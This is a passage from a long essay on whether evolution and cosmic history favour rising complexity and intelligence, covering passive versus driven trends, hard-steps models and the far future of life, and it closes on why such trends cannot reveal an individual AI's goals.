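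## Whether evolution favours complexity or only spreads out from simple beginnings

Kurzweil, Teilhard and Verdon treat the history of life as evidence that complexity tends to increase. Many biologists have assumed the same. *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* quotes the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea, who described this view as "still the conventional wisdom".

The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than any that lived three billion years ago, and this could have happened in two ways. In a driven trend, lineages are more likely to gain complexity than to lose it, whether they are simple or already complex. In a passive trend, lineages start near a lower limit on complexity and spread out at random. The average and the maximum then rise, even though lineages well above the limit are as likely to lose complexity as to gain it.

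The difference matters for forecasts. In McShea's example, if intelligence in primates rose passively, a species at the high end of the range, such as ours, is as likely to become less intelligent as more intelligent.

### A random walk beside a wall

In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the trend towards complexity is passive. Life began as something like a bacterium, close to the simplest thing that can live, so it had far more room to become more complex than to become simpler. Gould compared this to a drunk who staggers along a pavement between a wall and a gutter and always ends up in the gutter without aiming for it.

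A random walk shows how this works. Suppose many lineages start at zero, and each moves up or down by one at every step with equal chance, except that at zero it can only move up. After t steps, the average distance from zero is about √(2t/π). The table also shows what happens if the chance of a step up is 51 per cent:

| Steps | Chance of a step up | Average distance | Lineages within 10 steps of the wall |
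|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 8 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 80 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 225 | 0.2% |

Without any push upward, both the average and the record grow tenfold between the first row and the second. For 1,000 lineages, the record rises from about 34 to about 340.

Gould also cited the success of bacteria as evidence. In *Progress vs. Variation Part II*, prof-pangaea quotes his observation that bacteria were the only life for more than half of life's history, and that the most common form of life is still close to the minimum possible complexity. If every lineage had even a slight tendency towards greater complexity, almost none would have remained that simple. But a random walk without that tendency also leaves fewer lineages near the minimum over time, so chance alone does not explain why bacteria are still so common. A better explanation is that small, simple organisms have advantages,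 such as rapid reproduction.

*The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity* criticises Gould, taking him to mean that natural selection does not produce complexity. But selection can shape every step of a passive trend, as long as it favours simpler forms about as often as more complex ones.

Gould also warned against looking only at survivors, which makes horses seem to have grown steadily larger. For their first 35 million years, horses stayed between about 10 and 50 kilograms. After that, some lineages grew, some stayed the same size and some shrank. If the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had been the only survivor, hardly anyone would have noticed a trend toward large horses.

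### McShea's tests

In 1994 McShea described several tests for telling driven and passive trends apart. The easiest is to check whether the simplest members of a group become more complex along with the rest. If they do, the trend is probably driven, and if they stay as simple as they were, it is probably passive.

A more powerful test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts increases and decreases in complexity. *Evolutionary Trends* explains that the ancestor must be of intermediate complexity, because the descendants of a very simple one will probably be more complex whether or not evolution favours complexity.

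The last test uses subgroups far from the lower limit. Under a passive trend, the whole group has a long tail of complex species, but a subgroup inside that tail should spread about equally in both directions. If the subgroups also have long tails on the complex side, something is probably pushing them toward greater complexity.

Average complexity can also rise if complex species split more often or die out less often than simple ones, even when no lineage tends to become more complex. *Approaches to Macroevolution* notes that McShea does not count this as a driven trend.

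### Backbones, limbs and trilobites

McShea compared living mammals with relatives that resembled their ancestors and found that the backbone had become more complex about as often as it had become simpler. In *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity*, Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce (2019) also included fossils, using 15 measurements of each vertebra from 35 living mammals and 15 extinct relatives. They counted a backbone as more complex if its vertebrae differed more from one another.

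Jones and colleagues then compared seven models of how this complexity had changed. A random walk fitted badly, and adding a steady upward trend made the fit slightly worse. In the best-fitting model, complexity stayed near one level and jumped twice. The first jump came in the late Permian with the cynodonts, the group from which mammals evolved. The second, smaller jump came in the Cretaceous with the group that now includes horses, rabbits and people.

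They suggest that selection for stamina drove the jumps, because cynodonts show signs of a diaphragm and a faster metabolism. But among living mammals, metabolic rate explains only about 13 per cent of the variation in vertebral complexity after accounting for kinship. The best-performing model also had an advantage, because its jumps were placed where the group's earlier work had already found more varied backbones.

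Li, Brinkworth and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*, studied 1,136 living species with a different measure. They calculated how evenly the vertebrae are divided among the regions of the backbone, ignoring vertebral shape. The southern long-nosed armadillo has 7 neck vertebrae, 9 with ribs and 5 in the lower back, so it scores higher than Hoffmann's two-toed sloth, which has 6, 23 and 3.

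Li and colleagues' tests gave conflicting results. Increases significantly outnumbered decreases, as a driven trend predicts. But they had to estimate what the ancestors were like from living animals, and such estimates are least reliable when there is a trend. They also used Wang's (2001) version of the subgroup test, from *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, which splits a trend into driven and passive portions. Only about 25 to 32 per cent of the skew lay within groups, so they concluded that the trend was mainly passive with a driven component.

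The choice of measure can reverse a result. Many whales have similar numbers of vertebrae in the chest and lower back, so Li and colleagues rank this part of their spine among the most complex in mammals. Jones and colleagues left whales out but noted that whale vertebrae are highly uniform, which would make them simple on that study's measure.

Crustaceans provide the best evidence for a driven trend in anatomy. In *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008) measured how much the limbs along the body differ from one another. These differences had increased independently in most of the major lineages, and they judged the trend probably driven. Lineages that began with rows of similar limbs could hardly have become simpler by this measure, so increases in lineages whose limbs already differed are stronger evidence.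 In Science 2.0's *Increased complexity is this the first rule of evolution*, Adamowicz compares the separate branches to repeated runs of evolution, but adds that the trend does not describe all life, because bacteria are simple and among the most successful organisms.

Trilobites, extinct relatives of crustaceans, seem to have become simpler. Rock and Wills (2025), in *Quantifying the configurational complexity of biological systems in multivariate ‘complexity space’*, measured 385 segments from the middle part of the body in 36 genera. They recorded the number of segments, how much they differed and how irregular the differences were. Older genera tended to score higher on all three. The youngest, *Coronura*, lived about 402 million years ago and had 11 segments that were nearly alike.

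The sample was small, and Rock and Wills took their measurements from drawings, mainly to demonstrate the method. But earlier work had also found that the maximum number of these segments declined from the Cambrian to the Permian. A drive towards complexity in every lineage would not produce this decline, but random change could if trilobites began well above the lower limit.

Even bacteria may show a driven trend in the complexity of their genome sequences. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* applied the ancestor and subgroup tests to these photosynthetic bacteria and reported a driven increase. Overall, the studies support driven trends in some groups and some features, but not a drive toward complexity in life as a whole.

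### Lineages that became simpler

Some organisms that live inside others have become much simpler than their ancestors. *Sacculina*, a crustacean related to the barnacles, has a swimming larva with limbs, but the adult female grows through the body of a crab as a network of threads, with no limbs, segments or gut. Myxozoans, which live in fish and worms, descend from relatives of jellyfish, and their spores consist of a few cells. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of aphids, has about 640,000 base pairs of DNA, while its relative *E. coli* has about 4.6 million. In all these cases the host supplies much of what the organism inside it needs, so selection no longer preserves the parts or genes that once supplied it.

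Such losses are probably more common than fossils suggest, because soft-bodied parasites rarely fossilise. *Strong evidence for the evolution of decreasing compositional heterogeneity in SARS-CoV-2 genomes* reports a recent example, in which the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 became more uniform during the pandemic.

A lineage can also become simpler in one way and more complex in another. The ancestors of mammals lost skull bones while their backbones became more complex. In *From More to Fewer*, Adamowicz and Purvis (2006) tested an old claim that repeated parts, such as the segments of arthropods, evolve mainly by loss and fusion. If the remaining parts take on different jobs, the number of parts falls while the differences between them increase.

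### Parts that drift apart

McShea later argued for a general tendency toward complexity. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), he and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed the zero-force evolutionary law, under which the parts of organisms tend to become more different from one another when there is variation and inheritance but no selection or constraint. They compare this to a new picket fence, whose pickets start out alike but collect different stains and chips over the years. By complexity they mean only the number of kinds of parts and the differences among them, whether or not the parts do anything useful.

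In the simplest case, this is the same as Gould's walk. Suppose two parts start out identical, and a single trait changes at random in each. The difference between them cannot fall below zero, so on average it grows, but a large difference is as likely to shrink as to grow.

With two traits, random change slightly favours divergence. Someone on a flat field who takes a step in a random direction is a little more likely to move away from a given post than toward it. The chance of moving away is about 53 per cent at a distance of five steps and 50.3 per cent at fifty. More traits make the bias stronger. The law therefore describes a driven trend, though the drive weakens as the parts diverge.

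Under the law, unlike in a passive trend, increases in complexity should outnumber decreases even among parts that already differ, especially where selection is weak. In 2013 Leonore Fleming and McShea tested this on fruit flies. They compared normal flies with mutants kept alive in laboratories, many of which would soon die in the wild, and found that the mutants were significantly more complex. But their measure counts damage as complexity, so a fly with one crumpled wing scores higher than a healthy one. Outside the laboratory the law is hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute any decline in complexity, such as that seen in trilobites, to selection.

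Useful structures can also become more complex without becoming better. Fungi have a molecular pump with a ring made of three kinds of protein, whereas the ancestral ring had only two. In 2012 researchers rebuilt the ancestral proteins and found that one gene had duplicated, and each copy had then lost the ability to fill some of the positions in the ring, so the cell needed both. Biologists call this constructive neutral evolution. It can work as a ratchet, because losing either copy would now break the pump.

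Other work suggests that random mutations tend to simplify forms that are already complex. In *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, Dera, Nardin and colleagues (2026) cite models of leaves and teeth that show this tendency. A complex form requires precise instructions, so there are more ways to spoil it than to elaborate it. They conclude that it is hard to distinguish selection from random causes without measuring complexity in the fossil record.

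### Larger units and wider cooperation

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a different route to complexity in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). In several of their transitions, things that once reproduced alone became parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed bodies and some insects formed colonies. Such a unit can succeed if its members gain from dividing the work and the unit can keep them from cheating. Members often lose the ability to live alone, which makes the change hard to reverse.

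If evolution favours complexity, lineages should gain levels of organization more often than they lose them, even when they already have several. Under a passive trend, gains and losses should be about equal away from the lower limit of complexity. Some lineages have lost levels. Baker's yeast descends from multicellular fungi, and some sweat bees have returned to solitary life. But as far as anyone knows, mitochondria have never returned to independent life.

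Maynard Smith and Szathmáry did not think their theory gave a reason to expect lineages in general to become more complex. Complex cells also seem to have evolved only once, so nobody can estimate how often that would happen.

Adding a level of organization does not always increase variety. Dera and colleagues compared the outlines of 839 living species and found a wider range of shapes in single-celled organisms with complex cells than in bacteria. The range was narrower in multicellular organisms, perhaps because cells that must hold together and cooperate have less freedom. Rock and Wills found something similar in 64 species of ants. The heads of queens, males and workers could differ more in species with only one kind of worker than in all but one of the species with two kinds.

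Two books from 2000 extended the argument to human history. In *Nonzero*, the journalist Robert Wright argued that technologies such as writing and money create more situations in which both sides can gain, so people cooperate on an ever larger scale. In *Evolution's Arrow*, the evolutionary theorist John Stewart explained how a powerful manager can make cooperation advantageous.

In a simple example, two farmers share a canal. If both maintain it, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one does the work, the idler gets 5 and the worker gets nothing. Each farmer does better by idling, whatever the other does, so both idle and get 1. But if a ruler fines idlers 3, a farmer who idles gets 2 instead of 5 when the other works, and minus 2 instead of 1 when the other idles, so both do better by working. The ruler can then tax each of them 1 and still leave them with 2, twice what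 they got when both idled.

The same ruler could take 2.5 and leave them worse off than when neither worked. Selection among societies might still favour this arrangement if the ruler spent the money on an army, so cooperation on a larger scale need not benefit the people who cooperate.

If Wright and Stewart are right, the scale of cooperation should grow independently in different places and recover after collapses. Under a passive trend, large societies would break up as readily as they grew. States arose separately in Mesopotamia, China, Mesoamerica and the Andes, which supports their view. Recovery is harder to judge, because no single state has governed all of Rome's former western provinces since the empire fell there, but trade now connects those provinces with the whole world.

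### Convergence on the same designs

In *Life's Solution* (2003), the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued that evolution repeatedly produces the same designs. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, and dolphins resemble the extinct ichthyosaurs. Gould thought that a rerun of life's history would turn out very differently, but Conway Morris expected broadly similar results. On his view, separate lineages should converge on a few good designs, while unrestricted random change would tend to spread them apart.

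Some examples of convergent evolution are less independent than they look. Haug and Haug (2021), in *A new fossil mantis shrimp and the convergent evolution*, describe a lobster-like body that evolved in several groups of crustaceans. Their common ancestor already had a head of six segments, a thorax of eight and a rear section of six, so the groups began with much the same body. Several groups have also evolved a crab-like shape, but *Morphological diversity in true and false crabs* also found divergence, with adult false crabs varying more in shape than adult true crabs despite having fewer species.

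Dera and colleagues compared living things with 15,389 artificial shapes and found that life occupies only about 0.04 per cent of the range the shapes cover. This supports Conway Morris's view that evolution can produce only certain forms. But the shapes they rate as most complex are missing from nature, while living things cluster around simpler lines, rounded bodies and dense branches.

Simplifications also evolve repeatedly. Snakes and several groups of lizards lost their legs independently, and many cave animals lost their eyes. Convergence is therefore evidence that some designs, whether simple or complex, work especially well. It would support a trend toward intelligence only if intelligence evolved repeatedly.

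### Culture and technology

Chaisson suggests that some living systems may be close to the limits of their complexity. Technology may have further to go, and its rise in complexity could be driven even if biology's is not. Engineers change designs to improve them, whereas mutations arise whether or not they are useful. People can also copy the best version, combine ideas from unrelated traditions and write down what they have learned.

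This creates a drive toward better performance, which does not always mean greater complexity. Jet engines have far fewer moving parts than the large piston engines they replaced, and a cheap quartz watch keeps better time than an intricate mechanical one. Simple tools such as spoons and hammers are still common, so the minimum level of complexity has hardly risen.

Cultures can also lose what they have accumulated. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago, and its people later stopped making bone tools and largely gave up eating fish. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation. Learners copy the most skilled person they know, and most of them do worse, but a few do better. In his model, the average skill in a population of N people changes in each generation by

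−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is the typical loss in copying and β reflects how much learners vary. If α is seven times β, skill rises only when more than about 600 people learn from one another.

Archaeologists dispute whether Henrich's model explains why Tasmanians gave up fish and bone tools, since doing so may have been a sensible choice. If the model is right, culture has a drive that can make skills either more complex or simpler, and in a small, isolated population it makes them simpler.

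## Whether intelligence is bound to arise and complexity bound to last

Kurzweil, Sutton and Verdon all use the word "inevitable", but a driven trend towards complexity would not justify it. Evolution could favour complexity in every lineage and still produce only coral reefs and termite mounds. The whole history is inevitable only if intelligence had to arise and nothing will later undo the rise in complexity.

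### What one inhabited planet can show

We can infer very little about how often planets like Earth produce intelligent life from the fact that Earth did. Whether one habitable planet in two produces observers or only one in a billion billion, every observer lives on a planet where intelligent life evolved. Similarly, we couldn't work out the odds of winning a lottery by surveying only the winners. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because observers can only find themselves where observers are possible.

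The same effect weakens the argument that life must start easily because it started early. The geobiologist Daniel Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, estimate that life appeared within 200 to 800 million years of the Earth becoming habitable. But if intelligence takes billions of years to evolve after that, a planet where life starts late never produces observers. Observers would therefore tend to find that life began early on their own planet, even if most habitable planets stayed lifeless.

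### Hard steps and the lifetime of the Sun

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to learn more from a single planet by asking when intelligence appeared on it. The Sun will fuse hydrogen for about 10 billion years, and people appeared after nearly 5 billion. Nuclear physics sets the first figure and evolution the second, so there is no obvious reason for them to be similar. Carter considered the average time that evolution would need to produce intelligence if the Sun lasted for ever:

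- If it is much less than 10 billion years, people should have appeared when the Sun was young.
- If it is about 10 billion years, two unrelated processes happen to take about the same time.
- If it is much more than 10 billion years, most planets run out of time, and the few that succeed usually do so late.

Carter chose the third explanation, which implies that intelligence is rare. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) restated the argument with newer figures. Carter calls a step hard if intelligence cannot evolve without it and it is unlikely to happen in the time available. For example, throwing two sixes in a row is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

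As in Hanson's model, the chance that n hard steps happen within time t grows as t^n. On the rare planets where every step happens, intelligence arrives on average after a fraction

n / (n + 1)

of the available time. With one hard step the average is halfway, which matches 5 billion years out of 10. But later climate studies suggested that the brightening Sun will make the Earth too hot in only about a billion years. Humanity then arrived about five-sixths of the way through, which is the average for five hard steps. Carter accepts anything from four to eight, and favours five, or six if life began on Mars.

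The model also predicts that the steps will be evenly spaced on average. The table compares Carter's six candidates with the averages for six steps between the Earth's formation 4.6 billion years ago and a date one billion years from now:

| Step | Average in the model (billions of years ago) | Evidence (billions of years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 3.8 | 3.7 or earlier |
| Photosynthetic bacteria | 3.0 | about 3.5 |
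| Complex cells | 2.2 | 1.8 to 2.5 |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.4 | about 1.2 |
| Large animals | 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Human civilization | 0.2 in the future | now |

This match is weaker evidence than it looks. The model treats the dates of the steps as random points on a line, numbered in order, so many lists of six scattered milestones would fit about as well. Carter notes that each date could easily be off by as much as the average gap. The dates also don't show how hard the steps were, because steps with a chance of one in a hundred would produce the same averages as steps with a chance of one in a billion.

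*Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* objects that Carter treats the steps as independent, although each can happen only after the one before. Requiring a fixed order makes success rarer (720 times rarer for six steps), but it does not change the average time at which intelligence arrives.

The Sun's colour is a bigger problem for the model. If intelligence requires four hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has 10,000 times the chance of producing it. Small red stars last far longer than the Sun and are far more common, so most observers should live near one. Many planets of red stars probably always keep one side toward their star. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) notes that unless such planets are uninhabitable, the model makes our position near a yellow star unlikely.

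### Waiting for oxygen

Carter rejected his first explanation because he could think of no reason why intelligence should have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues reply that earth scientists can easily think of one, the lack of oxygen. The air contained almost no oxygen for about half of the Earth's history, and oxygen reached roughly its present level only about 400 million years ago.

| Development | Oxygen needed (per cent of today's level) | Share of Earth's history before the air had enough |
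|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001 to 0.4 | about 52% |
| Animals | about 0.1 to 1 | at least 52% |
| People | 53 to 59 | about 91% |
| Open fires | about 88 | about 91% |

The figure for people comes from the highest permanent settlements, where the air is thinnest. If the period suitable for people began 400 million years ago and will end in a billion years, humanity arrived about 29 per cent of the way through it. This timing would be unremarkable with one hard step or none, so it no longer supports five or six hard steps.

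Carter had already answered that oxygen is itself a product of life. Photosynthesis releases it, but oxygen builds up only if some of the carbon in dead organisms is buried before it can react with the oxygen. He suggests that sexual reproduction produced a greater variety of organisms, which buried more carbon. If so, the rise of oxygen had to wait for a hard step. Mills and colleagues cite models in which the rise to modern levels was only a matter of time once photosynthesis existed. But they accept that nobody knows how typical the Earth is. On a planet with different chemistry, rocks and volcanic gases might use up oxygen as fast as life made it.

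Their proposal also leaves Carter's coincidence partly unexplained. If oxygen takes about four billion years to build up for reasons unrelated to the Sun, it is still luck that this is close to the time available. But a match within a factor of two on one planet is not much of a coincidence.

Supporters of hard steps also point out that several of these steps seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give three reasons why a likely event might seem to have happened only once. Other examples may have died out without a trace. The first success may have occupied the niche and kept out competitors. Or it may have destroyed the conditions that made it possible, as oxygen destroyed the conditions in which life originated.

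The ancestor of plants and many algae acquired its photosynthetic parts by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago, but only three photosynthetic species of it are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had died out long ago, nobody would know that this had happened twice.

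Mills and colleagues do not claim that they have refuted the hard-steps model or that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. They suggest testing the model with telescopes that can analyse the air of distant planets. If they are right, oxygen should be common on old Earth-like planets, while a hard step at or before photosynthesis would make it rare.

### Crows, octopuses and people

Intelligence short of technology has evolved more than once. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, and some octopuses carry coconut shells to hide in. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago and had a small brain. Mammals and octopuses are much more distantly related, and their common ancestor was presumably a tiny marine worm, according to Mills and colleagues. Flexible problem-solving therefore evolved separately in at least three groups, which suggests that it is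 not a hard step for animals with complex nervous systems. This does not show that evolution favours intelligence in general, because a passive trend would also produce a few such lineages.

Technological culture, in which each generation builds on the tools and knowledge of the last, has produced machines and cities only in our own lineage. Mills and colleagues suggest that people may have prevented a second case by driving rivals such as the Neanderthals to extinction. This could explain why no other case arose in the past few hundred thousand years, but not why none arose before humans existed, such as among the dinosaurs. Land animals had enough oxygen for fire for about 400 million years before any of them used it. Mills and colleagues point out that an ancient industrial civilization might have left few recognizable traces, but there is no evidence that one existed.

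Technology probably needs a combination of traits that are each fairly common. Octopuses cannot make fire underwater. Most also live only a year or two and die around the time their eggs hatch, so they cannot teach their young. Crows can learn from their parents but have only a beak and feet to work with. Early humans had capable hands, long childhoods and large social groups as well as large brains.

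Once modern humans existed, the next steps may have been easy. They lived for almost 300,000 years without farming, then started farming independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. A change in climate seems to have made farming possible for many groups at about the same time, much as Mills and colleagues propose for oxygen and earlier life. But all these groups belonged to one species, so the repeated origins of farming do not show how likely such a species was to evolve.

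### Cream and coffee

Thermodynamics raises a simple objection to the claim that complexity will last. A system in equilibrium looks much the same everywhere, so it can be described briefly. In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, Aaronson asked for a definition of complexity and a proof that it is large in the middle of a system's history but close to zero at the beginning and end.

Aaronson and colleagues tried to demonstrate this with the coffee automaton, a simulated square grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting version, the program swapped one neighbouring pair of unlike particles at each step. In the non-interacting version, every cream particle moved one cell in a random direction at each step, and any number could share a cell.

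They estimated entropy by compressing the whole picture, and complexity by compressing a smoothed copy. To smooth it, they averaged each cell with those around it and sorted the results into mostly coffee, mixed or mostly cream. Entropy rose in both versions, while complexity rose and then fell.

Some of that complexity was an artifact of sorting the cells into categories by colour. Where the colour changes smoothly from one category to the next, tiny random differences decide which category each cell falls into, and the resulting ragged border makes the file larger. Aaronson and colleagues therefore used seven categories and smoothed cells that differed only slightly from the rest of their row. This nearly removed the peak from the non-interacting version but left one in the interacting version.

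Their proof that the non-interacting version stays simple relies on averages. The expected amount of cream in a cell depends only on its height and the time, and over large enough squares the actual amount stays close to it. Anyone who knows the cup's width and the number of steps can therefore calculate the blurred picture. For a cup 100 cells wide after 10,000 steps, describing that picture takes only about 20 bits for the two numbers, plus a fixed amount for the program.

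The peak in the interacting version was also a mistake. A few days after the paper appeared, the mathematician Brent Werness found a serious error, and Aaronson and colleagues acknowledged it in an update to their announcement. An earlier mathematical result implies that the interacting version also stays simple, and the peak probably came from ragged borders that the correction had missed. They still think complexity rises and falls in many closed systems, but they no longer regard this automaton as an example. Random swaps only blur the boundary, whereas currents in a real cup stretch the cream into tendrils. They suggested studying a tendril whose tip wanders through the coffee and leaves a trail of cream.

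Later papers still rely on the original result. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) treats the decline as demonstrated and applies the pattern to human society. *The Complex Brain Hypothesis* (2026) reproduces the curve.

Other measures do produce a peak. *Measuring Complexity through Average Symmetry* (2015) reports one in a similar simulation of an expanding gas, averaged over 100 runs. *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions* (2026) describes one for cream and coffee, but its measure counts the smooth change from white to black as complex, while Aaronson's counts it as simple because a short formula describes it.

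We could infer little about the universe even from a working automaton. A small compressed file can show that a picture is simple, but a large one does not prove that it is complex, because a better program might shrink it further. The simulated cup also lacks the universe's gravity and expansion. The correction is still relevant to inevitability, because it shows that a system can go from order to disorder without becoming complex on the way.

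### Thinking ever more slowly

An expanding universe might never reach equilibrium. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Time without end* (1979) that life in such a universe could survive for ever on a finite supply of energy. He disliked the alternative, a collapsing universe like the one Tipler later relied on, because it made him feel claustrophobic.

Dyson assumed that the laws of physics don't change and that protons never decay. He calculated that the last stars will burn out within about 10^14 years and that galaxies will lose most of their stars within about 10^19. Life would then have to survive on stored energy in an ever colder universe. He also assumed that a mind depends on its structure, not its material, so it could move into ever colder bodies.

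In his scheme, a mind's speed is proportional to its temperature, and the power it needs is proportional to the square of its temperature. Suppose it halves its temperature at each stage and makes each stage twice as long as the last. It then has the same number of thoughts in every stage but uses half as much energy as in the stage before. If the first stage takes one unit of energy, the total is

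1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

The mind uses two units of energy to have infinitely many thoughts. Tipler's computer also performs infinitely many steps, but in a finite time and with unlimited energy.

Waste heat complicates the plan, because the power that a cold body can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, faster than the power the mind needs. Below a certain temperature, the mind would overheat if it thought continuously. Dyson proposed that it hibernate, thinking for a while and then sleeping until it had cooled, with a smaller share of its time spent awake at each stage. Each stage would last longer, but the same number of thoughts would use no more energy. He estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could last for ever on less energy than the Sun emits in a day. In an interview with Web of Stories, he said that distant societies could also stay in radio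 contact for ever, though at a declining rate.

Dyson's scheme would let complexity last but grow only slowly. If the society doubled its complexity at each stage, it would need twice the power at the same temperature, which would cancel the energy saving. Every stage would then use as much energy as the first, and no finite supply would be enough.

### If the expansion keeps accelerating

Dyson wrote before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman examined what happens if dark energy has a constant density. Each observer then has a horizon about 18 billion light-years away, and nothing beyond it can ever affect them. In roughly two trillion years, expansion will have stretched the light from everything outside our local supercluster so much that nobody could detect it. Energy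 from those regions will also be out of reach, so the total supply of usable energy is finite.

A finite supply of energy would be enough for Dyson's plan, but the horizon also gives space a minimum temperature, about 2 × 10^−30 kelvin. A mind that began at room temperature could halve its temperature about 107 times before reaching this limit. After that, thinking more slowly would save no energy per thought, so that supply would allow only finitely many thoughts.

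Krauss and Starkman argue that life must end even without constant dark energy. Matter and radiation thin out as the universe expands, and they calculate that no civilization could collect an infinite amount of energy from them. A civilization that hibernated would also need an alarm clock to wake it. If the clock has a one-in-a-million chance of failing during each sleep, it will last for about a million sleeps on average. It could last for ever only if its chance of failing during each sleep fell fast enough, even as the sleeps grew longer. In warm surroundings, the clock would also need power.

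They argue that computers that use almost no energy would not solve the problem, because a mind with finite memory must eventually erase something to learn anything new, and erasing information produces heat. A mind that never erased or observed anything could only repeat a finite set of thoughts. This argument assumes consciousness is a kind of computation. Dyson later replied that it applies to digital minds, which work in separate steps, but might not apply to analogue minds, which use continuously varying quantities.

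The question remains open partly because nobody knows what dark energy is. If it is weakening, as some recent galaxy surveys suggest, the minimum temperature may disappear, but the difficulty of collecting energy would remain. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) concludes that life could not last indefinitely under most proposed models.

### What "inevitable" could still mean

A weaker claim is that intelligence was bound to arise somewhere. If N planets each have a small, independent chance p of producing it, the chance that at least one does so is about

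1 − e^(−pN)

With 10^22 suitable planets, intelligence is almost certain to arise somewhere if p, the chance of it arising on each planet, is 10^−20, but has only a 1 per cent chance if p is 10^−24. The Earth's history cannot show which figure is closer, because observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence arose. In an infinite universe with endless variety, anything possible would happen somewhere, but that would include intelligent species dying out and planets where life never got beyond bacteria.

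At most, "inevitable" could reasonably mean that the universe was bound to have a long but temporary period in which complexity and intelligence could arise. Dyson estimates that stars will shine for up to about 10^14 years, some 7,000 times the present age of the universe, and life that stored energy could continue after that. On Earth, about a billion years of this period remain. The period does not guarantee that any particular planet will produce intelligence, or that intelligence will survive where it appears.

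## Whether a cosmic trend predicts an individual AI's goals

Even if complexity were certain to keep rising for billions of years through machines, people who build an AI would still need to know what it will want. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark's account of a debate between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Page saw digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution and thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. His confidence makes sense only if free digital minds would choose good things.

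Four arguments lead from the trend to the goals of an AI:

- **Part and whole:** the universe moves toward complexity, so the things it produces aim at complexity too.
- **Means:** almost any goal requires energy and computation, so an AI will increase complexity whatever it wants.
- **Selection:** systems that grow outlast the others, so the AIs that remain will be those that pursue growth.
- **Understanding:** an AI that understands the cosmos well enough will see its direction and adopt it.

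The argument from means supports a prediction about what ambitious agents will acquire, and the argument from selection supports one about which systems become common under competition. None of the four arguments supports a prediction about what a particular AI will want for its own sake.

### Part and whole

Hendrycks also quotes Schmidhuber, who takes comfort in being a tiny part of a "grander scheme" that leads the universe toward higher complexity. The parts of such a scheme may not share its direction. Parts sometimes share a property of the whole, as when every seat on a moving train moves with it, but individuals' goals often differ from the pattern their actions produce.

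A traffic jam on a motorway moves backward at roughly 15 kilometres an hour, because cars leave it at the front while others join at the back. Every driver in it wants to go forward, so someone who inferred the drivers' aims from the jam's motion would get the direction wrong.

The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar case in 1971. In his model, two groups of people live on a grid, and people move only if fewer than about a third of their neighbours belong to their own group. The groups usually end up sharply separated, although everyone would have been content in a mixed neighbourhood.

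The rise of entropy is a much better established cosmic trend than the rise of complexity, and everything organisms do increases entropy. If people's goals matched cosmic trends, people would want to spread heat and disorder. Yet someone who tidies a room just wants a tidy room, even though tidying it adds to the world's entropy. Chaisson, whose figures are among the main evidence for rising complexity, denies that the rise has any goal.

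A better version of the argument considers the process that made the agent instead of the whole universe. Natural selection gave animals a desire for food and mates, so a process can shape what its products want, but they need not want what the process favours. Selection favours reproduction, yet the world's average number of children per woman has fallen from about five in the early 1960s to fewer than 2.5 today, even as most people have become richer. People inherited desires that used to lead to many children, and contraception lets them satisfy those desires without having any. Unlike the history of stars and galaxies, training directly influences an AI's goals, as natural selection influenced animals' desires.

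### Means

An agent with more energy, matter and computing power can usually do more to achieve its goal. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Arbital makes such a mind easier to imagine by supposing that rich aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would still grow food, and they would do scientific research if it led to better factories. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could make the same plans without being paid.

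Suppose this AI and a flourishing society of free and happy people each capture the whole output of the Sun, about 4 × 10^26 watts, and use it in structures with a total mass of 4 × 10^22 kilograms, about half the mass of the Moon.

| Measure | Paperclip maximizer | Flourishing society |
|---|---|---|
| Kardashev rating (Sagan's version) | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Energy rate density (erg/s/g) | 10^8 | 10^8 |
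| Functional information | High for making paperclips | High for supporting people |
| Logical depth | High, after long research and design | High, after a long history |
| People who enjoy the result | None | Many |

The trend fits both equally well, so it cannot show which of the two goals an AI has. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If A and B are two possible goals and E is the observation that an AI increases its energy use, then

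new odds of A against B = old odds × P(E given A) / P(E given B)

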